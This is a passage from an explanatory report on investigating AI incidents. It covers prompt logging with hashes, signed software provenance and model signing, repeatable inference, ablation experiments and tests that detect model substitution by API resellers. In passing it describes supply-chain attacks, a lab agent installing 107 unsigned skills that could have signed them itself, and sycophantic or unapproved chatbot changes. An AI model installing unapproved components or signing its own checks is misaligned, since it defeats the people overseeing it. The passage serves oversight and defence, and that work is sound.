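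32 bytes × 1,000,000 = 32 megabytes,

plus one copy of each version of the prompt. If the company used 50 versions during that time, the copies would add 12.6 megabytes. The total of about 45 megabytes is less than a five-thousandth of the original amount.

This works only if many requests share the same text. If the harness inserts the current time into the prompt, nearly every request has a new hash. The company can avoid this by saving the template once and logging the inserted values separately.

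Long agent sessions can also waste storage, because the harness typically resends the whole conversation at each step. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes, saving the whole conversation every time takes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5,100 kilobytes, while saving each addition once takes 200. Listing the hashes of everything in the input at each step adds about 41 kilobytes. In Claude Code, such lists would have shown the earlier blocks of reasoning disappearing from one request to the next.

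Hashing saves little space on material that differs for every request, such as messages and search results. At 20 kilobytes per request, a million requests still take up 20 gigabytes. A company with a very large service might keep this material for a shorter time and keep the shared components and hashes for years.

The same division helps with privacy because the company can store personal material separately, restrict access to it and delete it sooner, unless the law requires otherwise. The remaining log can still reveal something about a user, for example if it records that a health assistant retrieved an article on HIV treatment for them.

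Hashing doesn't make personal information anonymous. Someone who knows that a hash represents a six-digit order number can hash all one million possibilities and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to personal text before hashing it. When a customer asks for a chat to be deleted, the company can delete the text and the secret value. An investigator would then still know that the input included a saved memory, but not what it said.

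OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed not to store data from some business customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in these cases. But the developer could probably still log which versions of its own model, router and classifiers handled each request, because these details contain nothing the customer wrote.

Companies may also regard their prompts and harness code as trade secrets. They can keep a record without publishing either one, and investigators can read the text under a confidentiality agreement. Ezell and colleagues note that companies are also unsure how detailed records would affect their legal liability. A record showing that a manager approved the line about generosity could help someone suing the shop. Records could also help the shop by showing that another company's component had changed, or by quickly ruling out a suspected cause,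 as Anthropic's telemetry did for the five Claude Code transcripts.

A company that controls both the stored text and its hash could replace them after an incident. Signatures can make this harder. The company could also send the hash to the user with each response, so the user has a copy from that time. Users might then compare hashes and discover who was in the same A/B test, which the company may want to keep secret. To prevent this, the company can add a different random value to the prompt before computing each hash and give that value only to investigators.

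## Signed provenance from the software supply chain

A digital signature can show whether someone has altered a stored record. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. If even one character of the record has changed, the check fails. Software makers already use signatures to prove that a program was built from the stated source code by the stated process.

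Signed provenance matters because most users never run the source code that developers write and review. A build system turns that code into a package, which reaches users through download sites, and an attacker can interfere at any point. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, lists real examples. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build system and added malicious behavior during each build, so a review of the source code would not have revealed it. In another case, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that was not built from its stated source code.

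Outsiders had a similar problem with Grok in July 2025. They could read xAI's published prompts but couldn't check whether Grok was using them.

### The parts of an in-toto attestation

An attestation is a signed statement that a given component was produced, reviewed or run in a stated way. The open-source project in-toto maintains a common format for such statements. Following in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the invented outdoor shop could record its approval of revision 42 of the refund assistant's prompt in four parts:

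1. **Subject.** This is the content hash of the prompt, 7c1e, with an optional name such as "system prompt, revision 42." A program that checks the attestation matches it to a file by the hash alone. Renaming the file makes no difference, but editing it does.
2. **Type of claim.** A web address identifies the kind of statement, such as an approval, a build record or a test result, so that software knows how to read the rest.
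3. **Contents.** Here the shop records that manager 3 approved the text at 13:05 for use in the live refund assistant.
4. **Signature.** The manager's software puts the statement in an envelope and signs it. The documentation for DevGuard, a security tool, compares this to a sealed letter, because the seal shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it, whatever the letter contains.

The signature proves that someone with manager 3's key made the statement. It doesn't prove that the manager read the prompt.

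Some developers already use this format for agents. The software library nono defines claim types for instruction files and multi-file skills. By checking signatures, the harness in the Cincinnati lab could have refused to load the 107 skills its agent installed, since nobody at the lab had signed them. The lab would have had to keep its signing key on another machine, because the agent could run commands on the lab's computer and might otherwise have signed the skills itself.

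### The levels of SLSA

An attestation is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and SLSA grades that process. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has a *Build* track for building software and a *Source* track for managing its source code (SLSA, 2025). The table summarizes both tracks.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the package was built, but may be unsigned | A version control system stores every revision |
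| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The history is permanent, and the system attests to each change as it happens |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds from affecting each other or reaching the signing key | The system continuously enforces the organization's own rules |
| 4 | No such level | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

The source track suits system prompts because they are text files that people edit. At level 4, approval applies to the final text, so if editor 12 adds a line during the review, someone must review the new version. Approval also applies to only one setting, so moving approved text somewhere else requires another approval. xAI may well have approved the eleven old instructions when it first used them, but under this rule that approval would not have covered adding them to the bot's input in July 2025.

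The rules have exceptions that an investigator should check. An organization may let a "trusted robot" make changes without the second approval. SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, which would be hard to guarantee for an AI agent that acts on text from web pages and emails. An organization may also erase parts of the history for legal or privacy reasons and keep the log of those deletions private.

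SLSA's claims also cover only revisions made after an organization adopts the track. A repository that opened with a single commit, as xAI's did, would have no attested history for prompts that predate that commit.

### Sigstore and append-only logs

Companies that sign software have to keep their keys secret and replace any that leak. Sigstore, another open-source project, spares them much of this work. A developer or build service logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the signature to that identity. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating AI models and datasets, explains that Sigstore also logs identities and signatures so that people can consult them when they verify a file.

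This log, called Rekor, accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that its purpose is to ensure "a signature cannot be produced and then hidden."

Logs like this typically use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value covers the whole log. This takes three rounds for eight entries and about 20 for a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator needs to supply only one other hash per round.

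Adding entries changes the final value too, but the operator can prove that the new log begins with the complete old one. If the operator alters or deletes an entry, it cannot prove this to anyone who saved an earlier final value. A dishonest operator might still show different logs to different people. Outside witnesses can prevent this by comparing and signing the final values, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes building witness support into the log itself.

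If the shop logged the hash of revision 42 on June 3, it could not later replace the prompt with a harmless one and present that as the original. But the log would not show whether the shop had also used prompts it never logged. A public log would also reveal how often the shop changed its prompts. The shop could avoid this by running its own copy of Rekor, which Sigstore allows, and asking an outside auditor to act as a witness.

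### Valid signatures on malicious packages

An attack on May 11, 2026 produced malicious packages with valid signatures. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how it worked against TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran the proposed code with access to resources that it should not have had.
2. The code put malicious files in a cache that the project's release process would later reuse.
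3. The release process loaded these files. They took a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

The attacker published 84 malicious package files under TanStack's name, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attestations for the TanStack packages accurately named the project's repository, build service and release process, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

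The SLSA project says the build service met only Build level 2, although some reports described the attestations as meeting level 3. Level 3 forbids the shared cache and exposed signing credentials that the attack relied on. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its explanation matches its published requirements. The project also concedes that level 3 would not have corrected the unsafe setting that let the attacker's code run.

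The release runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An investigator should therefore keep the build system's ordinary logs as well as its signed statements.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. SLSA compares it to the ingredient list on food packaging, and compares its own rules to the safety practices that make the list credible.

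CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for these lists. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), both now have AI extensions that cover models, datasets, configurations and provenance. The tool kBs-aibom produces CycloneDX lists for AI systems while they run. It marks whether each detail was declared, inferred or left unresolved, and points to the evidence, so an investigator can see whether a model name was copied from a settings file or observed in a response.

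Governments have begun to define what these lists should contain. On May 12, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published seven groups of minimum elements for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the elements are voluntary but could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, an international group of agencies updated the minimum elements for software in general. The updated elements also apply to AI and hosted services, although ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency involved, adds that these may need further elements.

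A bill of materials normally describes a release, so it does not replace the shop's log of which release handled each request.

### Model signing and its adoption

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced a standard way to sign AI models. The signer hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

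NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models when users upload them and to check the signatures on its servers, Mihai Maruseac said in *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 OpenSSF interview.

However, the software that starts a model often downloads whatever files are at a given address without checking these signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that some publishers now sign their models but that checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. Many ordinary software packages also lack signatures. PyPI (2025), the main public collection of Python packages, reported that 17% of uploads in the previous year had an attestation.

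OpenSSF also plans to sign datasets and the instruction and skill files that agents use. Maruseac expected this to need few changes because the signing library already treats a model as a collection of files. Combining different claims about a model is harder. The current format allows one claim per file, so a model that has gone through many steps could need tens of files. One proposal would put each claim on its own line in a single file, but then someone could delete a line, such as a poor test result, unless another signature covered the whole file.

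If these records become common, they could make some investigations much faster. Google (2025) hopes tamper-proof records will automate a significant part of the work after an AI system is compromised. Maruseac gave the example of marking a dataset as outdated and having software list every model trained on it. The shop could search the same way for every release that contained the line about generosity.

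### A signed release of the refund assistant

Suppose the shop stops renting its model. It downloads an openly published one, fine-tunes it on old refund chats, and runs it on its own servers. To save memory, it quantizes the weights, storing them at lower precision. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of the size.

The shop's release contains the quantized weights *Q*, the system prompt *P*, the tool definitions *T* and the harness *S*. If H stands for the content hash, the release's manifest is

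M = (H(*Q*), H(*P*), H(*T*), H(*S*))

and H(M) identifies the release as a whole. Adding a comma to the prompt changes H(*P*), and therefore also H(M).

The model's developer and the shop make an attestation at each step:

| Step | Who signs | Inputs | Output | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Training data and code | Original weights | Training settings, software versions |
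| Fine-tuning | Shop's training system | Original weights, old refund chats | Fine-tuned weights | Training settings, filters applied to the chats |
| Quantization | Shop's build system | Fine-tuned weights, calibration data | *Q* | Precision of each part, software version, compiler settings |
| Packaging | Shop's build system | *Q*, *P*, *T*, *S* | Manifest M | Signed approvals of the prompt, tools and harness |
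| Deployment | Release manager | M | Permission to run | Servers, start time, share of customers |

Each attestation identifies its inputs and output by their hashes, so an investigator can follow the release back to the original weights. *Atlas* (2025), a research framework for AI provenance, strengthens this chain by including each attestation's hash in the next one. Nobody can then replace the record of the training data without also replacing every later record.

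Fine-tuned and quantized weights need their own attestations because the developer's signature covers only the original file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current methods require hashing and signing the whole model again after even a small update.

Before the assistant may start on a server, a verifier program checks the release:

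1. It hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest.
2. It checks that each signature belongs to the person or system authorized for that step. A valid signature from the training system is not enough to permit deployment.
3. It checks that the output of each step is an input to the next.
4. It checks that two people approved the exact prompt, tool definitions and harness in the release.
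5. It confirms that the attestations are in the append-only log.
6. It checks that the release manager has permitted this release on this server and has not withdrawn the permission.

The last check is necessary because old signatures remain valid. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage site could substitute an older signed model, perhaps one with a known fault. The shop must still be able to go back to an old release deliberately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. To allow this, the release manager can sign a new permission for the old hash.

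If a check fails or the verifier crashes, the assistant should not start. Otherwise, an attacker could get around the verifier by deleting a signature. Kliukovkin has proposed a similar rule for KServe, a widely used platform for running models. The proposal includes a mode that only warns about problems, but it is meant as a temporary step and offers no security guarantee.

Checking the files need not add much delay if they are hashed during the download. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 gigabytes of files, a plain download took about 37 minutes, and hashing the files as they downloaded added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing them afterward instead added about 20 minutes. The test did not measure how long signature checks take, but that time doesn't depend on the size of the model.

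A verifier that runs only at startup can miss later changes. Another program on the server could alter the files after the check, and KServe can restart a model without checking its files again. The harness could reduce this risk by making the files read-only and hashing the prompt again for each request.

Once the assistant is running, the harness should log H(M) with every request. An investigator who finds the hash in customer A's record can then identify the exact prompt, the two people who approved it and the chats the shop used for fine-tuning.

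### Rebuilding from source

Content hashes, signed approvals and append-only logs need few changes to work for AI systems, since weights, prompts and code are all files. Separation of duties also applies, so an editor can write a prompt, a manager can approve it, and a build system that neither controls can sign the release. In a very small company, one person might hold all these roles, and the extra signatures would then offer little protection.

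Companies need to sign the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that they often sign only the weights or the packaged program, while people continue to edit templates and configuration files. The paper's attack exploits this gap, and signing and checking everything together would have prevented it.

Another way to verify ordinary software is to rebuild it. If an independent party starts from the same source and gets exactly the same file, the original probably came from that source. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that Debian, a free operating system, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages this way. A matching rebuild on a separate, uncompromised system would have been strong evidence against the kind of tampering that occurred in the TanStack attack.

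Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders can do the same for quantized models. They took the 200 most-downloaded collections in GGUF, a common file format for running models on personal computers, and left out two that contained no model weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded all the inputs needed to reproduce its files. They all omitted the build environment, such as the compiler settings and the type of processor, which GGUF has no field for.

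The files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. Using only the details on the models' information pages, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on one type of computer after they added the precision of each part of the model and found the right setting for how the compiler combines multiplication and addition. The settings that the publisher omitted therefore explained nearly all of the failures. Four collections from one publisher are a small sample, so the success rate could differ for other models.

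The calibration file was a bigger obstacle. It records which weights matter most, and quantization software produces it by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai had the same model, text and software version as the publisher, but none of their 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's. The values typically differed by about 0.0055%. Using their file instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantized model. They recommend that publishers release the original calibration file and sign its hash.

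Training is harder to repeat than quantization because it involves far more arithmetic, often spread over thousands of chips. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common number format, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences early in training can grow into different weights. Developers can force a fixed order on the same hardware, but this slows training.

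Even if a large training run could be repeated exactly, doing so could cost many millions of dollars, and outsiders rarely have the data. If a repeated run gave different weights, an investigator could not tell whether someone had tampered with the original or the chips had rounded numbers differently.

Accepting a close match instead of an exact one would not solve this. Liu and Tsai measured how much quantized files normally vary between computers and looked for changes outside that range. Their method detected random tampering above a certain amount but missed a deliberate change to one small part of the model. For training, an investigator therefore usually has to rely on records the developer made and signed at the time.

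### Inputs that arrive at run time

A release is complete before the first customer writes, so its attestations can cover only some of the possible causes of customer A's refund. They would cover the line about generosity, and also the outdated help article if the shop treated its articles as part of the release. The memory of an earlier exception and the failed order lookup arose while the assistant was running, so only a record of the request could show them.

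Tools on other companies' servers are also outside the release, so signing the parcel tracker's definition would not prevent the tracker's behavior from changing. Even software that the shop installs itself may depend on other packages, as some of the pinned tools in Chen and colleagues' test did. A high SLSA level for one package does not extend to its dependencies. SLSA's *Current activities* describes a draft track for dependencies.

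Some AI companies sign individual actions as well as files. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors and found that two, apparently Anthropic and Google, sign the tool calls their models make. The signature ties each call to the model that made it and to the tool and values it used. It also covers any reasoning the model did before the call. But only the company that issued a signature can verify it. If the shop and its developer disagreed in court about whether the model had issued a refund, the shop would need the developer's help to check the signature.

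### Hashes of hosted models

A customer who rents a model cannot inspect or hash its weights. The developer could publish a hash for each model ID or include a signed one with every response, but the customer would have no file to check it against. A signature would prove only that the developer made the claim. Special hardware can provide stronger evidence of what ran on a server.

A published hash could still be useful years later. Suppose a court orders Anthropic to provide the preserved weights of a retired model. If Anthropic had put their hash in a public log when it released the model, an expert could confirm that these were the weights it had committed to then. Without that hash, the court would have to trust Anthropic's records. Anthropic would need to log a separate hash for every version it used, including any quantized copies.

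This would not cover the rest of a hosted service, so the developer would also have to sign the versions of its request router and safety classifiers. Companies could do this without publishing the components, although attackers might learn from frequent changes to a classifier's hash when to test it again.

### Changes that bypass review and changes that pass it

Signed approvals would have been most useful against a change like the one xAI described in May 2025, when someone edited Grok's prompt without the required review. If xAI's servers had accepted only prompts with two valid approvals, the edit would not have reached the bot unless the person who made it could turn off the check or use a colleague's key.

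The signatures could also have helped test xAI's explanation that the change was unauthorized. A prompt with no valid approvals would support that explanation, while two valid approvals would contradict it. But signed records would not show whether a senior person had privately asked for the edit.

The July change might have passed every check. xAI did not disclose whether anyone had reviewed the code update it blamed. If two engineers had approved the update without noticing that it added old instructions to the bot's input, both signatures would have been valid. The signatures would have helped investigators find the responsible code quickly, but would not have kept the old instructions out of the input.

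OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code were both deliberate releases, so a verifier would have confirmed that the right people had approved the right files and let both releases run.

Signatures offer even less protection if a company's leaders want the harmful behavior. SLSA's guidelines are meant to reduce the risk from insiders in an organization that users already trust. They do not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. If an owner orders employees to give a chatbot a political slant and two of them sign the new prompt, the release has all the approvals it needs.

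A company can require signed test results as well as approvals. The shop could refuse to run any release that wrongly promises refunds in more than 0.5% of test chats. If revision 42 did so in 3% of them, the verifier would block it even though manager 3 had approved the line about generosity. A similar rule could have stopped the GPT-4o update only if OpenAI's launch tests had already included one for sycophancy.

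## Re-running an incident and checking a model from outside

Signed releases and request logs can establish which components a company was using when something went wrong. An investigator with access to those components can rerun the case to look for the cause. But the same configuration can produce different answers, so a single replay proves very little, whether or not it repeats the fault.

### Why the same input can produce different answers

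The most familiar reason is random sampling. The draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and nobody can repeat them if the seed wasn't saved.

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word), which should remove the randomness but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

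The cause was the number of requests the server was handling together. Servers process requests in batches to save money, and the software on the chip adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. For a small batch, it might split a sum between two parts of the chip and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For a large one, it might give the whole sum to one part, which computes ((a + b) + c) + d. As in training, rounding can then make the totals differ slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model produces.

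A model's output for the same request can vary because the number of other requests in the batch changes with traffic. Thinking Machines found that the variation does not come from the unpredictable order in which parts of the chip finish their work, which is a common explanation. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got exactly the same result every time. An investigator who replays a case when traffic is light may therefore get an answer that the model would not have given when traffic was heavy. Customers can't tell from their own logs how many other requests were in the batch.

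One changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then ran them again under normal traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost none of the later tokens matched in most pairs.

Agents add another source of variation, because the outside world has changed since the incident. The harness can feed the saved tool results back to the model, as in the mock replay of the Agent Execution Record, but only until the model makes a tool call that the original run never made. To avoid this problem, the investigator can give the model the recorded conversation up to just before the harmful step and sample only its next action, many times. This method needs no live tools, but it holds fixed everything the model had already written,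 so it misses any effect that a prompt line had through earlier turns.

### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines solved this by writing *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

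Later measurements found larger slowdowns. In a test by Gond and colleagues, the server produced 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and the rate fell to 415. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

Both teams looked for cheaper methods:

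- **LLM-42** generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of requests never need this correction, and requests that don't have to be repeatable skip the check.
- **CoRun** reads each prompt separately, then generates answers in batches that it always fills up to the same size, with dummy entries if necessary. It was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant software.

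CoRun is inefficient when few requests are running, but it suits an investigator who wants to replay one case hundreds of times. Zhao and colleagues support it with a mathematical argument and a fairly small test, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. Their guarantee holds only if the weights, settings, seed, hardware, software and the way the model is split across chips all stay the same, so an investigator would need a record of them all.

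A deterministic server also can't reliably recreate an answer that an ordinary server produced. It gives the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the customer got. To replay an incident exactly, the company must have been running deterministic software when the incident happened, which means accepting the overhead on all traffic it might later need to investigate.

### Measuring the effect of one line

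Fortunately, an ablation doesn't require an exact copy of the original answer, because it compares how often the behavior occurs.

Suppose the invented outdoor shop replays customer A's case 200 times with the line "settle complaints generously" and 200 times without it. Each run gets a new seed, since repeating one seed on a deterministic server would give the same answer every time. The shop alternates between the two versions so that any change in the developer's systems affects both. It decides in advance what counts as a promise, and the person who labels the answers doesn't know which prompt produced them.

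| System prompt | Runs | Refund promises | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Without the line | 200 | 4 | 2% |

The difference is 13 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the shop repeated the experiment, is

√(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 8 to 18 points. This is strong evidence that the line makes the promise more frequent in this case. The ratio is less certain because there were only four promises without the line. Promises were 7.5 times as common with it, but the interval for the ratio runs from about 2.7 to 21.

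The shop needs this many runs because even the full configuration usually produces the correct answer. If the true rate is 15%, ten replays have about a one in five chance (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20) of producing no promise. If the behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs, even 200 replays will miss it about 82% of the time. Neither xAI nor Anthropic published enough detail about its ablations for outsiders to rule out chance.

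Like the shop's A/B test, the experiment can't show what caused the one answer customer A received. If the replays match the original conditions, at least 13 out of every 15 promises made with the line would not have happened without it. The line is therefore a very likely cause, but the counts don't rule out that customer A would have received the promise anyway.

Saving the seed would not settle this. Removing the line changes the probability of every later token, so the same random draw may select a different word for reasons unrelated to generosity. Running the shorter prompt with the saved seed would give the shop only one more sample.

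The result also applies only to the model that the shop tested. If the developer has retired the original, the shop might test its successor on the recorded conversation. However, Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing another model's conversation imitates the other model's style, and that the effect was still measurable six turns later. The successor might therefore behave more like the old model than it would in a new conversation.

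### Changes that do harm only together

Customer A's assistant had also retrieved an outdated help article that allowed 60 days for returns. To find out whether the line and the article did more harm together than separately, the shop can run each of the four combinations 200 times.

| | Current article (30 days) | Old article (60 days) |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the line** | 1 promise (0.5%) | 4 promises (2%) |
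| **With the line** | 6 promises (3%) | 30 promises (15%) |

Starting from the harmless version, the line alone adds 2.5 points and the old article alone adds 1.5. If their effects simply added up, the combination would produce promises in 4.5% of runs. It does so in 15%. The extra 10.5 points are called the interaction:

(15 − 2) − (3 − 0.5) = 10.5 points,

with a 95% interval of about 5 to 16.

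This explains how harmful changes can pass their tests. If one team had tested the line with the current article and another the old article without the line, both would have found few promises. OpenAI described a similar problem with GPT-4o in April 2025, when changes that had each looked beneficial were harmful when combined.

The table also shows why it is a mistake to divide the blame into percentages. Removing the line from the harmful version reduces promises by 13 points, and replacing the article reduces them by 12. These reductions add up to 25 points, although the harmful version produced only 15. Most of the promises needed both components, so they are counted in both reductions.

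Conversely, either component might be enough on its own to produce the behavior. An investigator who removed one at a time would then see no change and wrongly clear both. Their effect would appear only in a run with both removed.

The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Customer A's case had four suspected causes, including the saved memory and the failed order lookup. Each can be present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 3,200 runs at 200 per combination. The shop could start with a few runs of each combination and then concentrate on those whose results differ. An investigator with dozens of suspected causes would have to use other evidence, such as the dates of changes, to shorten the list.

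### Version names and fingerprints

The shop can run these experiments because it controls its own prompt and articles. But it rents the model, so it depends on the developer's labels to know whether it is still testing the same model.

These labels are easy to misread. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format as the older alias claude-sonnet-4-5, but it refers to a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs starting with that generation.

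OpenAI designed the label chat-latest to point to different model snapshots over time. OpenAI's API changelog lists four updates to the label between June 24 and November 24, 2026, but doesn't name the snapshots. An investigator can use the dates to work out whether two responses probably came from the same snapshot, but can't use the label to request an old one. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

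A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them without changing their names. If a shop's refund assistant using either model had misread a photo of damaged boots on September 23, a replay a week later might have read it correctly, and the shop could have wrongly concluded that the error was random.

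OpenAI once offered a more detailed label, system_fingerprint, which is a code returned with each response. According to OpenAI's guide to the seed parameter, the code identifies the "current combination of model weights, infrastructure, and other configuration options". If the code changes, an investigator can infer that something in the request or on the server was different, but not what. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the same code doesn't guarantee the same output. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that OpenAI now lists the seed parameter as deprecated.

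When a customer buys access through a reseller, the reseller passes on these labels and can forge them. The text of the answers is the only evidence the reseller can't simply relabel.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a formal test that uses that text to check whether an API's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights.

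The auditor sends the same prompts to both several times and measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The test then computes

D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

If answers from the same source match in 40% of positions, but answers from different sources match in 30%, D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. If both sources run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero. To estimate how large D could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute D each time.

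In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in 77.4% of trials (the median across types of alteration), with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarks (hidden patterns in the text that identify its source) and weights stored at lower precision. In a harder version that compared characters, the test detected every swap between different families of models and about three quarters of swaps between similar Llama models.

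Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models, in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

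A test can fail because the company used another model, but also because of lower precision or a mistake in the sampling settings. For a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, outsiders have no published weights to use as a reference. They can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, which may show that the API has changed but not whether it was serving the stated model to begin with.

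### Later tests and their error rates

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, cheaper check, which requests a single token at a time and compares the probabilities that the API reports for it. The check could detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. If someone ran it every hour, an investigator could look up when a model changed. But it works only if the API reports probabilities, and the API for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not.

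In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 unofficial services that claimed to resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with an existing method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and 37% through the resellers. They note that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that an endpoint that passes could later switch models.

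Two problems make the error rates of such tests hard to control. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, and dishonest ones may replace only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these cases in three steps:

1. It uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is, compared with what that model would normally write.
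2. It finds the temperature at which the whole set of answers looks most typical. This removes differences that affect every answer, such as an unusual sampling setting.
3. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compares the count with what honest settings can produce.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none in the same comparison. That test was designed to detect any difference, so once the researchers set its threshold high enough to tolerate honest variation, it could no longer detect when a substitute answered a small share of requests.

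The test in *API-TAIL* can also miss substitutions. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model served by its own developer, the test caught no cases at a 10% substitution rate and only 7% at 25%. At the same rates, it caught 69% and 98% when a different company served that older version, so how the substitute is run can matter as much as which model it is.

This method needs only prompts, answers and weights, so an investigator could in principle apply it to saved logs from the day of an incident. Most other tests show only what an endpoint is serving now.

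Tian found that conversation length can also cause errors. Auditors usually collect their reference answers in new conversations, but models answer differently late in a long one. For example, when asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B gave 3 in 94% of new conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. As a result, Model Equality Testing with references from new conversations rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of trials for each of the nine models Tian tried.

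Tian's alternative, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model four times, then ranks all five replies, including the reseller's, by how closely they resemble the claimed model. An honest reply has a one in five chance of coming last, so a single last place is weak evidence of substitution. Four in a row would happen by chance in only one of 5⁴ = 625 audits. In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. The 16 calls to the official model cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

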